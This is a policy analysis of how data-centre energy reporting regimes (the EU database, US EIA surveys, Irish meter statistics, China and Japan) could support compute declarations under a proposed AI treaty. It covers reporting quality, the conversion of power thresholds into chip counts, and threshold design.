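The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives states only 120 days to file their registers, and the two comment periods take up at least 90 of those days before any American company has to send in a figure. Congress could use the law that implements the treaty to exempt the collection from the usual procedure, which would be much safer than asking an agency to declare an emergency. Alternatively, the government could get a form approved before the treaty takes effect and leave it unused until it is needed. The EIA already has at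 least one standby form like this, and reporting is mandatory whenever the agency activates it.

Abbey, who took over the agency in September 2025, has chosen a gradual approach to surveying data centres. According to Kearney, Abbey expects the pilots to build "a patchwork quilt" of knowledge before the main survey. If the EIA keeps to its timetable, the first national survey will come about three years after the emergency survey.

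### Statistics from electricity meters

Ireland's Central Statistics Office measures data-centre electricity use from meter readings, so it does not depend on operators answering a survey. It gets the readings from the company that runs the distribution network, identifies the meters that serve data centres, and adds up their consumption. It reports that data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024.

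The Irish figure comes from meter readings, so an operator cannot lower it by ignoring a survey or answering one carelessly. The network company already needs accurate readings for billing. The readings are also frequent enough to show changes within a year, which an annual return cannot do. For these reasons, meter data could later help inspectors find undeclared sites.

A meter reading covers a whole site, so it mixes IT energy with cooling and, in a colocation building, combines all the tenants. A data centre inside a university or a bank may share a meter with offices. Electricity that a site generates for itself may never pass through the network's meter, which could become a serious gap in the United States, where WIRED reports that many developers are building their own power plants. Statisticians also need their own list of sites before they can begin, so that they can identify which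 meters belong to data centres.

The network company's customer records contain an address and an account holder for each meter. A treaty official could use these to locate a site and often to identify its operator. The Central Statistics Office publishes only totals, without addresses or account holders.

The United States may be moving partly in the same direction. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 1 December 2026 and that the act requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of electricity suppliers. The evidence for the Form 861 requirement is thin. *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026) confirms that the Senate had passed the bill by 25 November but does not mention the form. If the act does include the requirement, American electricity suppliers would become a second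 source of information on data centres, separate from the operators.

商傳媒 also reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate grid, has approved a proposal for utilities to list customers using 50 MW or more in a large-load registry. Unlike the EIA's survey, the registry would identify particular customers. But at Scher and Thiergart's rate of about 1,000 H100s per megawatt, a site could hold nearly 50,000 H100s without being listed.

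### The EU's energy statistics

European countries also report data-centre energy use to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, separately from the European database. Under Regulation (EC) No 1099/2008 on energy statistics, member states send Eurostat annual consumption figures by sector. A 2022 amendment added data centres as a category within commercial and public services.

The regulation defines data centres as the Energy Efficiency Directive does, but the statistical category has no minimum size. A national figure should therefore include small server buildings that never appear in the European database. Governments can compile the figure from surveys, administrative records or estimates, so its quality may vary between countries.

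The return gives one set of energy figures for a whole country and does not identify sites, operators or equipment. It could support a compute declaration only by setting an upper limit. If a state's data centres used 5 TWh in a year, the state could not plausibly declare AI chips that would have needed 8 TWh.

### China and Japan

China comes closest to an official count of computing power. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes national totals for data-centre capacity, in standard racks of 2.5 kW, and for computing power, in exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second). It reported 8.1 million racks and 230 exaflops at the end of 2023. The racks amount to about 20 GW of equipment capacity.

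Converting China's published total of 230 exaflops into H100-equivalents would give a misleading number, because the total combines ordinary servers and supercomputers with AI chips. At the draft treaty's 990 trillion operations per second for each H100, the result would be about 232,000. A chip's speed also depends heavily on the length of the numbers it processes, and an H100 is many times faster on 16-bit numbers than on ordinary 32-bit ones. A treaty would have to specify a number format before anyone could compare China's total with another country's. The published figure does show that a large government is willing to disclose its national computing power, and some negotiators might have expected such disclosure to be the hardest thing to obtain.

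Japan collects data on data centres' energy use and efficiency but not their computing power. Its Energy Conservation Act requires annual reports from any company that uses energy equivalent to at least 1,500 kilolitres of crude oil a year, or around 700 kW of continuous electricity use. The threshold applies to the company's total use, so a firm with ten small data centres can fall under the law even if none of them would reach the European threshold alone. Since 2022 the government has also set a benchmark PUE of 1.4 for data-centre operators.

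### The regimes compared

The table marks a treaty field as covered if the authority would hold the information, even if it could not publish or share it. The entry for Form EIA-872 is provisional because the EIA has not yet published the form's questions.

| Regime | Legal force | Threshold | Unit reported | Treaty fields covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European database | Mandatory | 500 kW installed IT power | One data centre, yearly | Facility operator; location, compute operator, interconnects and dates in part |
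| EIA pilots, 2026 | Voluntary | None stated | At least one site per company | Location and facility operator, for the reported sites |
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Planned as mandatory; not stated in the notice | 1 MW IT design capacity | One data centre or campus, yearly | Probably location and facility operator |
| EU energy statistics | Mandatory for member states | None | National energy total, yearly | None |
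| Irish metered statistics | Official statistics from network records | None stated | National electricity total | None published; meter records give location and often facility operator |
| Japan's Energy Conservation Act | Mandatory | 1,500 kilolitres of oil equivalent a year | Company, yearly | Facility operator |
| China's national totals | Official totals | None stated | Country, in racks and exaflops | Total computing power, for the country only |

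## How many sites report and how reliable the returns are

The European form covers more of a treaty declaration's fields than any of the other schemes, but in the first round most data centres did not submit it. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counts 770 reporting data centres out of an estimated 2,199 in the EU, a response rate of 35%. The consultancy EY and two research institutes carried out the assessment using anonymised returns for 2023. They saw only some of the entries and counted all returns received by 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline.

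### The first round

Response rates differed enormously between countries.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Returns | Response rate | Returns known to exceed 500 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 262 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 114 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 39 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 37 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 18 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 21 |
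| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 7 |
| Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia | 173 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 608 |

Estonia did send figures for three sites, but it gave ranges instead of exact numbers, so the study team left them out.

Germany supplied 44% of all returns, and the response rate for the other 26 countries together was only 25%. Germany has its own register and penalises operators that fail to comply. The Netherlands was the only other country whose national law included penalties at the time, according to Dietrich (2025), *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*. Penalties may have raised response rates, though France had no penalties and achieved a higher rate than the Netherlands. The Green Web Foundation's *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* mentions no known consequences for companies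 that failed to report, so perhaps nobody had yet enforced the penalties.

### Why nobody knows the compliance rate

The 35% is a response rate among data centres of all sizes. The compliance rate, meaning the share of sites above 500 kW that reported, cannot be calculated because the number of such sites in the EU is unknown. No member state could supply a full list of its data centres, so the study team relied mainly on Data Center Map, a commercial directory in which operators list their sites voluntarily, and added figures from industry associations where it could. The resulting estimate does not separate sites above the threshold from those below it.

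The assessment gives the number of large sites that reported as 608, but the size bands in another of its tables add up to 597. A total of 608 would mean 28% compliance if all 2,199 data centres in the directory were above 500 kW, and 55% if only half were. The true rate could also be below 28%, because the directory is aimed at companies selling data-centre services and probably misses many sites that firms run for their own use. The assessment's conclusion describes the 35% as a share of "eligible" data centres, which is wrong because about 100 of the 770 were below the threshold.

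The response rate also depends on the choice of directory. The team cites another directory, Cloudscene, which lists 529 data centres in Germany. Using that number would cut the German rate from 73% to 63%.

An official who based a treaty declaration on the database could not tell other governments how complete the database was. The European Commission does not know either, and it cannot send reminders to operators it has not identified. Finding the missing sites would take other evidence, such as electricity records.

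### Why returns and figures were missing

Governments caused some of the gaps. Dietrich reports that most countries had not finished collecting the 2023 data by 31 January 2025. Three had not named the national representative who gives operators access to the database, so operators there could not report. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to build a collection system. Some companies may have thought the first deadline had moved to May 2025.

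At a workshop in March 2025, 75% of the 71 people who answered a question about the reporting process called it difficult or fairly difficult.

Colocation causes a more lasting problem, because tenants hold the information about the servers and contracts often forbid the facility operator to pass it on. Colocation sites account for 54% of the data centres that reported. Uptime Institute (2025) says that the duty to collect equipment and traffic figures from tenants "has proved to be unworkable". Equinix, a large colocation company, issued instructions to its tenants, but Dietrich found that these specified the servers' efficiency instead of their performance, which the regulation requires. Another operator considered sending tenants a general letter and hoping that nobody would answer.

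A facility operator can meter a tenant's electricity without the tenant's help, so power and energy figures depend less on tenants' cooperation than equipment figures do, which would include chip counts.

### The quality checks

The study team first compared related entries, checking for example that a site's IT energy did not exceed its total energy. More than 95% of entries passed each comparison, but some of the tests were very easy. One required only that a site's annual energy use in kilowatt-hours be numerically at least as large as its installed IT power in kilowatts. A site would pass if it ran its equipment at full power for one hour. Even so, about 21 of 756 data centres (2.8%) failed. Some may have barely operated that year, but most had probably entered a figure in the wrong unit.

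The team then tested whether ratios between entries were realistic. The test that flagged the most sites used full-load hours, the year's energy use divided by installed power. This is the number of hours the equipment would have to run at full power to use that much energy. The colocation building described earlier, with 10.5 million kWh and 2,000 kW, has 5,250 full-load hours. A year has only 8,760 hours, so a higher result normally means a figure is wrong. This test flagged 183 returns, typically with fewer than 50 hours or more than 8,760. A test of PUE flagged 94 returns, many of which gave no usable figure, and a test of power density flagged 80.

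The assessment classes 76.8% of data centres as reliable, which its conclusion rounds up to about 80%. This figure is hard to interpret because only 68.7% passed the full-load test, and the 183 failures on that test exceed the 151 failures listed overall. A site could apparently fail the test and still count as reliable. For a compute declaration, 68.7% is the better guide, because an official estimating the number of chips would need both power and energy figures, and the full-load test compares them.

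The assessment attributes the implausible figures to faulty measurements, typing mistakes and misread units, and to a few sites that really were unusual. The European database had no automatic validation in the first round, so it accepted impossible figures without a warning. The logical checks in the 2026 amendment should catch many of these.

Stricter filters could discard accurate returns from new data centres as errors. A data centre that has just opened may run its cooling with almost no servers inside, which gives a very high PUE. The study team accepts such values when other entries explain them. A treaty body would have to be just as careful, because large new sites are the ones it would most want to know about.

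### A worked example

The average installed IT power in the returns was 17,075 kW. Running at full power all year, that much equipment would use about 150 GWh (17,075 kW × 8,760 hours). The average reported IT energy was 15.5 GWh, which implies that the equipment ran at about 10% of its rated power.

The medians are far more consistent. Median installed IT power was 1,287 kW, enough to use 11.3 GWh in a year, and median IT energy was 5.4 GWh. That is a load of about 48%, which is believable for an ordinary data centre. (It is only a rough figure, since the two medians may come from different sites.)

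A few wildly wrong entries can distort an average but barely change a median. Suppose an operator with 1,287 kW of equipment enters the figure in watts. The database then shows 1,287,000 kW, or nearly 1.3 GW, for one building, which is more than the 0.95 GW that all the German sites together reported.

The assessment's totals support this explanation. About 723 data centres reported installed IT power, so the average of 17,075 kW implies a total of around 12,300 MW, but an annex gives 3,739 MW. The study team presumably removed some implausible entries before calculating the annex total, though it does not say so. Seven median-sized sites reporting in watts instead of kilowatts would account for the difference. For total energy use, the same comparison gives 14.8 TWh against 14.1 TWh, a difference of about 5%. The worst errors therefore seem to be in installed IT power, which is unfortunate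 because that figure gives the upper limit on how many chips a site can run.

Even the annex contains some odd figures. French sites reported 1,311 MW of installed IT power and 2,417 GWh of total energy use, while German sites reported less power (947 MW) but almost twice the energy use (4,609 GWh). Operators of half-empty buildings may have reported the rated load, as the form allows, or the data cleaning may have missed a unit error. At the German ratio of power to energy, the French energy figure would correspond to roughly 500 MW. The other 800 MW would be enough for about 800,000 H100s at Scher and Thiergart's rate.

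The annex also confirms that a national total can reveal a single site's return. Only one site reported in Malta, so the published national figures of 0.64 MW, 7.95 GWh and a PUE of 1.40 are that site's own. Dividing the energy by the PUE gives 5.7 GWh of IT energy, slightly more than 0.64 MW of equipment could use running at full power for a year. Anyone reading the annex can therefore see that the site's return contains a small error.

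### The later rounds

The second round, covering 2024, was due by 15 May 2025, and a dispute over confidentiality damaged it. The EU regulation keeps individual returns secret, but the Netherlands had passed a law to publish them and posted all its forms from the first round. Operators feared that other countries would follow. Dietrich reports that several hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, refused to give their data to the database or to their colocation operators. They also told those operators not to report on any building where a hyperscaler was the only tenant.

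Whole buildings rented by hyperscalers are probably the worst ones to leave out of a compute declaration, because they may well house large AI clusters. Analysts therefore can't treat the missing returns as a random sample and estimate the total by scaling up from the sites that reported.

Investigate Europe's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* reports that technology companies had already obtained the secrecy rule through lobbying. The Journal, an Irish news site that worked on the same investigation, says Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope led the lobbying. Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the rule could breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes requests for the returns in all 27 member states and a complaint to the convention's compliance committee. If the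 complaint leads to publication, foreign governments could read returns for individual sites, but more companies might refuse to submit them.

The Dutch returns are the best public evidence on the second round. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) counts 104 returns, 24 more than a year earlier. Three estimates of the number of Dutch data centres, 184, 194 and 289, give response rates of 57%, 54% and 36%. But 27% of the reporting sites, with 48% of the floor space, left out their energy use. These sites were on average about two and a half times as large as the others, so a simple count of returns overstates how much of the country's capacity the data cover.

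Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) concluded that confidentiality concerns had compromised the 2025 round and that the publication of Dutch data had exposed persistent quality problems. The European Commission now has a public dashboard with national and EU totals, and plans to assess the returns regularly. The latest EU-wide response rate appears to be the 35% from the first round. The only figure for the second round is the Dutch range of 36% to 57%, and no rate seems to have been published for the third, which was due in May 2026. The Journal reported in April 2026 that Ireland had missed the first two deadlines.

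Industry cites the weak data to argue against further rules. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) calls minimum performance standards premature because there is not yet a robust baseline from several reporting rounds. Its concern about the data is reasonable, although some of the companies it represents are partly responsible for the gaps.

### The reporting lag

Each return covers the previous calendar year, so AI chips installed on 1 January 2026 first affect the return due on 15 May 2027, more than 16 months later. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires an update at least every 90 days, so a treaty register would have had at least five updates by then.

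Installed IT power is a yearly average, so chips that arrive mid-year take even longer to appear in full. The colocation tenant's AI servers, installed on 1 July 2026, would first count at full power in the return due in May 2028, more than 22 months later. If the tenant removed them before the end of 2027, no return would show the full amount.

Late returns lengthen the delay further. The European Commission was still receiving figures for 2023 in June 2025, so equipment from January 2023 could have taken 29 months to appear.

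### How much error a declaration can tolerate

The returns may still be good enough for their original purpose. PUE is a ratio, so if an operator enters both total energy and IT energy in the same wrong unit, the mistake cancels out. Analysts can remove absurd values before they calculate an average, and the remaining errors partly offset each other. A response rate of one in three can be representative if the missing sites resemble those that reported. An energy average could probably still be useful if a quarter of the returns were unreliable, as long as the errors were not all in the same direction.

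Inspectors check treaty declarations one site at a time, so errors at different sites do not cancel out. At 1,000 H100s per megawatt, a 5% error in the power of a 10 MW site amounts to 500 H100s, about 30 times the size of the smallest cluster the draft treaty covers. To detect an extra cluster of that smallest size, 16 H100s, the site's declaration would have to be accurate to 0.16%. With a threshold of 1,000 H100s, it would only have to be accurate to 10%, which a carefully checked power figure might achieve. Operators can count their chips exactly, so a treaty with a low threshold should require that count and use energy data only as a check.

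Treaty declarations would need to cover almost every site, because a single omitted building could hold enough chips for a prohibited training run. Frequent honest mistakes would also make deliberate misreporting harder to punish. If a quarter of operators file figures that cannot be right, an inspector who finds another impossible figure has little reason to suspect cheating, and an operator who hides a cluster can plausibly blame a misplaced decimal point.

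## Converting a power threshold into a number of AI chips

An official who has an accurate power figure for a data centre still has to work out how many AI chips that power could run. The calculation is one division:

number of chips = installed IT power ÷ server power per chip

The power threshold has to be divided by the whole server's power per AI chip, because installed IT power also covers the server's ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards. NVIDIA lists a maximum power of 700 W for the H100 and 10.2 kW for the DGX H100, its standard server with eight of these chips. The chips account for 5.6 kW of the server's maximum and the other components for 4.6 kW. Each H100 therefore adds about 1.28 kW (10.2 kW divided by eight) to a site's installed IT power.

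At 10.2 kW per eight-chip server, the European reporting threshold of 500 kW corresponds to about 390 H100s. A company could install 49 of these servers, with 392 chips and a combined rating of 499.8 kW, without having to report to the European database. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s corresponds to two servers and about 20 kW (the chips alone would draw 11 kW). The European threshold is therefore about 25 times too high for this limit, the strictest proposed. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1,000 H100s per megawatt is slightly high, since a megawatt of these servers holds about 780.

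Even 390 chips is a maximum, because a real cluster also needs storage, management machines and switches between the servers. Epoch AI allows for these by multiplying a chip's rated power by 2.5, which covers servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. For an H100, that gives 1.75 kW of total site power. With a PUE of 1.3, about 1.35 kW would be IT power, so 500 kW of IT power would correspond to about 370 chips. The two estimates differ by 6%, which is close enough for choosing a threshold.

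The official also has to use a divisor that covers the same equipment as the power figure in the law. Epoch AI distinguishes between the power of the chips, the servers, all the IT equipment and the whole facility. At a site with a PUE of 1.3, dividing the whole facility's power by 1.28 kW would overstate the number of chips by 30%.

### The newest systems

NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 Rubin chips. NVIDIA announced on 17 November 2026 that the rack had shipped. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that its maximum power is 180 to 220 kW, depending on its settings. Racks of the previous generation, the GB200 and GB300, need 120 to 140 kW. At 220 kW, each Rubin chip accounts for 3.06 kW, so 500 kW corresponds to only 163 chips.

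Each of those chips is much faster than an H100, by a factor that depends on the length of the numbers it processes. NVIDIA lists 4,000 trillion operations per second for a Rubin chip on 16-bit numbers and 17,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The H100 performs about 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. (Its datasheet lists double these figures, on the assumption that the chip can skip half of the numbers.) A Rubin chip therefore counts as about 4 H100-equivalents for 16-bit numbers and 8.8 for 8-bit numbers.

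The export-control measure, TPP, does not remove the difference. An H100 scores about 15,840 in either format, but a Rubin chip scores 64,000 in one and 140,000 in the other. The draft treaty defines its H100-equivalent using 16-bit numbers, so it could count less than half of what a Rubin chip can do. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA designed the chip this way because it expects most AI work to move to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. A treaty would do better to count every chip in the format that gives it the highest score.

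The table shows how much computing power 500 kW can support with each chip generation. It uses the upper end of each rack's power range, and the GB200's speed is derived from Chu and colleagues' ratios.

| System | IT power per chip | Chips in 500 kW | H100-equivalents, 16-bit | H100-equivalents, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 1.28 kW | 392 | 392 | 392 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 1.94 kW | 257 | about 650 | about 650 |
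| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 3.06 kW | 163 | about 660 | about 1,440 |

More computing power therefore fits under a fixed power threshold with each chip generation, but the latest gain depends heavily on the number format. On 16-bit numbers, the Rubin chip is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200's and needs almost 1.6 times the power, so nearly all of the gain in speed per watt is in the shorter formats.

The least certain number in the table is the power of a Rubin chip. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, sizes cooling for 227 kW per rack, or 3.15 kW per chip. It also allots 5 MW to a group of 1,152 chips, or 4.3 kW each, which presumably includes cooling and other overheads. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for eight-chip Rubin servers, puts 64 chips in a rack of about 225 kW, or 3.5 kW each. NVIDIA also advertises 40,000 Rubin chips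 in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW each. Taken literally, these figures mean that 500 kW could run from 115 to 200 chips.

Operators can also change the figure. Chu and colleagues explain that the chip's power limit is a software setting with two defaults, 2,300 W and 1,800 W, and users can choose any lower value. The higher default raises the rack's power draw by 20% but its speed by much less. NVIDIA projects that its power-management software and careful planning of the site's power supply could together let a site run up to 40% more Rubin chips.

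An operator could fit more chips under the European threshold by capping the power of each rack. At 220 kW per rack, only two racks fit, with 144 chips in total. If the operator capped each rack at 166 kW, a third would fit and the site would have 216 chips, each somewhat slower. The European rules count "nominal" power demand, and an operator could argue that the capped figure is the nominal one. A treaty form should require the manufacturer's maximum rating, whatever cap the operator has set.

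### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. The figure comes from its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which found that efficiency had doubled every two years. The first H100s went on sale in 2022, and four years of 40% annual improvement would multiply efficiency by 3.8. In the table above, the computing power that fits into 500 kW rises by a factor of 3.7 on 8-bit numbers but only 1.7 on 16-bit numbers. The trend seems to have continued only for users who accept 8-bit numbers.

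Legislators would have to cut a threshold in kilowatts by 29% a year to keep exempting the same amount of computing power. A threshold of 500 kW in 2026 would have to fall to 357 kW in 2027, 255 kW in 2028 and 130 kW in 2030. Few laws change that often, and the European Commission's next review of its own scheme is not due until the end of 2028.

Better training methods make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues note that training efficiency triples each year, which also cuts the size of the smallest cluster that monitors must cover by a factor of three. Combined with better chips, this gives a factor of 4.2 a year. A threshold of 500 kW would then have to drop to about 120 kW after one year and 28 kW after two to keep out models of the same ability. Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research partly because gains in training efficiency would eventually make even consumer computers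 dangerous. Expressing the threshold in H100-equivalents would correct for better chips but not for better training methods.

### How much training fits under 500 kW

Most of the treaty drafts limit the total number of operations used to train a model, so the useful comparison is with what an unreported site could do in a year:

training operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

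Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. An H100's peak speed is 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 392 of them running at 40% utilisation for a year (31.5 million seconds) would perform about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. With the 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, the same chips would perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year.

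Even the lower result is about five times the draft treaty's ban limit of 10²⁴ operations. The site would pass the monitoring limit of 10²² operations in 18 hours and the ban limit in about 75 days. Koopmanschap and Barten list a separate limit in the same draft, 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model, which the site would pass in a little over a week. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A company could do that much computation at the site in ten months without appearing in the European database.

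The other drafts are far more permissive. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ operations, a total the H100 site would need about two years to reach. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both require a licence from 10²⁵ operations and set the ban at 10²⁷, which the site would need two centuries to reach. A government that joined a treaty of this kind could probably accept the 500 kW threshold for a while, as long as the chips were H100s and the company had only one such site.

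Newer chips shorten these times considerably. A site with 163 Rubin chips, training on 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. It would pass the draft treaty's ban in ten days and the limit of 10²⁵ in a little over three months. On 16-bit numbers, its yearly total would be only about 8 × 10²⁴. Few developers trying to finish a prohibited run before anyone noticed would accept that loss of speed.

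### Ordinary data centres above the threshold

A threshold in kilowatts also produces the opposite error, because it covers many sites that have few AI chips or none. The median site in the first European round had 1,287 kW of installed IT power, enough for about 1,000 H100s, but it might instead run a bank's payment system and a few hundred company websites. Applying the conversion to all 3,739 MW that European operators reported for 2023 would give 2.9 million H100s, far too many for a year in which the chip had only just come onto the market.

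Nobody has counted how many sites above 500 kW contain AI chips, because no register records this. Energy figures give a rough idea. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* reports that AI servers used 40 TWh in 2023, up from 2 TWh in 2017. American data centres used about 176 TWh that year, so AI servers accounted for about 23%, not counting the energy used to cool them. That proportion has surely grown since. But companies concentrate AI chips in very large buildings, so the share of sites with many AI chips is probably much lower than AI's share of energy use.

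Because of this error, ordinary operators would have to complete treaty paperwork about equipment they do not own. The treaty body's staff would also receive thousands of entries with no bearing on AI, and any inspector sent to a web-hosting company would be unavailable to visit a site relevant to the treaty.

### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the power threshold would require the least new law. Facility operators already know their installed power and can report it without asking their tenants for information, and Germany's national register already goes below the European minimum. The difficulty is that the threshold would have to fall a long way. The table gives the IT power equivalent to the point at which each of three proposals begins monitoring or licensing.

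| Proposal | With H100s | With Rubin chips, 16-bit | With Rubin chips, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: 16 H100-equivalents | 20 kW | 12 kW | 6 kW |
| *A Narrow Path*: 10¹⁷ operations per second | 130 kW | 76 kW | 18 kW |
| *Keep the Future Human*: 10¹⁸ operations per second | 1,290 kW | 760 kW | 180 kW |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 100 kW. Registering all those above 100 kW would be laborious but possible. At 6 or 20 kW, though, the law would cover a few cabinets in an insurance company's basement, and even a willing government would struggle to find every operator the register should include. A lower kilowatt threshold therefore suits only the more permissive treaties, and legislators would have to keep lowering it.

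A threshold in H100-equivalents would avoid most of these problems. It uses the same unit as the draft treaty, does not cover ordinary data centres, and stays at the same amount of compute as chips become more efficient. A technical annex could list the value of each chip model, so companies would only have to multiply and add. However, compliance would be harder to check. The authority can find sites above 500 kW from grid connections and building permits, but it has no outside evidence of which companies own seventeen H100s. It would have to rely on owners to declare their chips honestly or on sales records from the chip makers. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips.

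The authority could also keep a power threshold as a screen and add a question about chips. Every site above, say, 500 kW would state how many AI chips it has, and a site with none would write zero and skip the rest of the treaty form. This is close to Scher and Thiergart's suggestion to exclude data centres with few AI chips on the basis of self-reports, with physical inspections to confirm them. The question would take an ordinary operator perhaps a few minutes a year, and a false zero would be a specific lie that one visit could expose. However, the screen would still miss every site below it. At 500 kW it would miss sites with more than 1,400 H100-equivalents by the 8-bit count, so it would need to be nearer 150 kW even for the loosest proposal in the table.

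None of these rules would cover a company that divided its chips among several buildings. Ten rooms with 49 H100 servers each would contain 3,920 chips and could perform about 4.9 × 10²⁵ training operations in a year, yet every room would be under 500 kW. Applying the threshold to the total power of all sites under one owner would cover that company. Japan already applies its energy-reporting threshold to a company's total use, so this approach has been workable in at least one country.

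Whether developers would train this way is disputed. Epoch AI has described how a training run could span a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. That forecast concerns companies with no reason to hide their training runs. Scher and Thiergart point out that without an agreement, large runs would stay in a few large data centres, but anyone violating a ban would have good reason to spread the work across sites. They conclude that monitors may have to cover even relatively small data centres.

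Adding up a company's sites has its own faults. A retailer with one eight-chip server in each of 300 shops would be counted as having 2,400 H100s, though slow links between the shops might make them useless for training a large model. A company could also evade the rule by dividing its chips among subsidiaries or renting chips instead of buying them, so the rule would have to count the chips a company controls rather than those it legally owns.

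For a treaty with a threshold near 1,000 H100-equivalents, the best choice is probably the power screen with a chip question, set at about 150 kW and backed by a company-wide total in H100-equivalents. The screen would give the authority a list of buildings it could check without relying on chip owners, and the company total would cover chips spread across smaller rooms. For the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, no power screen would be low enough to help. A state would have to require whoever has the chips to report them, and use the energy register only to find the larger sites.

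## Adding chips and interconnects to the reporting form

None of the energy forms described so far has a question about AI chips, so a government that wants one will have to add it. The European return has an entry for the computing capacity of a site's servers, and extending an existing entry is usually easier than persuading legislators to add a new one. But this entry measures ordinary processors and would give a treaty body almost no information about AI chips.

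### The server-capacity entry

Operators enter the combined SERT score of their servers. SERT, the Server Efficiency Rating Tool, is a test from SPEC, a non-profit that writes computer benchmarks. According to SPEC's *The SERT 2 Metric and the Impact of Server Configuration* (2021), the tool runs several workloads, each made up of small test programs called worklets. SDIA's *IT Hardware Utilisation Efficiency (%)*, a guide from an industry alliance, lists worklets for the processor, memory and storage. A processor worklet might repeatedly compress a file, encrypt data or sort a list. The tool measures how many of these tasks the server completes each second and how much electricity the server draws.

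The result can be a performance score (tasks per second) or an efficiency score (tasks per second per watt). The European entry is for performance, which Uptime Institute describes as transactions per second on the processor worklets. Operators can add up performance across servers, but not efficiency. Two servers that each complete 1,000 tasks a second on 500 W complete 2,000 tasks a second together, but their efficiency is still 2 tasks per second per watt. Equinix told its tenants to report efficiency, so nobody could meaningfully add up the figures they supplied.

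Under the European Commission's rules, operators can look up a score in a table of processor part numbers instead of running the test. This works for a web server but not for an AI server, because the score doesn't reflect the AI chips. A DGX H100 contains two ordinary Intel processors and eight H100s, so 49 of them, with 392 H100s in total, would get the same scores as 49 web servers with the same Intel processors. The underlying standard, *Energy Efficiency measurement methodology and metrics for servers*, applies to general-purpose servers with up to four processor sockets.

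A treaty analyst might still find the entry useful. A DGX H100 has a maximum power of 10.2 kW, while an ordinary server with similar processors might need about 1 kW, so a building full of AI servers would have roughly a tenth of the usual score per kilowatt. A very low ratio in a new building would be worth following up. In an older building it would mean little, because installed IT power covers all the equipment, while the score may cover only servers installed since June 2024.

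The European Commission's 2025 assessment of the first European returns leaves out this entry, so it does not show how accurate the scores were. Colocation operators probably had few scores to report. *EU EED labeling scheme* (Dietrich and Rahkonen, 2025) reports that two such operators had received capacity figures from fewer than 5% of their tenants and could not check them.

### Proposals to measure AI chips separately

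In March 2025 Uptime Institute told the Commission that operators should never add capacity scores for ordinary servers to those for servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip, because the scores were incompatible. It proposed separate entries, with GPU servers measured in trillions of operations per second. It also wanted operators to state which measure they had used, since some were already reporting results from a different benchmark.

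At a workshop on 18 June 2025, the consultants and the Commission presented a draft label with one figure for ordinary servers, one for servers with GPUs or other accelerators, and one for storage. Dietrich and Rahkonen called this a reasonable first step and suggested making the figures compulsory from the 2028 operating year. The consultants' second report, which followed in the autumn, proposed total processing performance (TPP) as the measure for AI chips, according to DIGITALEUROPE's response (2025). The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the same measure, so the energy label could have included almost exactly the figure a treaty needs.

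It would have been voluntary, though, and Dietrich (2025) doubted in *EU label and performance value proposals move ahead* that the section on computing performance would be kept. The European Commission's March 2026 draft left that section off the label and did not change the SERT entry.

Industry had lobbied against the measure. DIGITALEUROPE's *Proposal for the draft EU sustainability rating scheme for data centres* (2025) had described sites with accelerators as "a particular challenge" for any rating. In its later response, the association argued that an AI chip's arithmetic units are rarely the bottleneck, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. It put utilisation at 35% to 45% of the theoretical peak and compared using TPP to judging a car by the volume of its cylinders. It also objected that TPP relies on manufacturers' specifications,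 which there is no uniform way to verify. It would prefer a new benchmark from a standards body such as SPEC, and no computing measure on the label before 2030.

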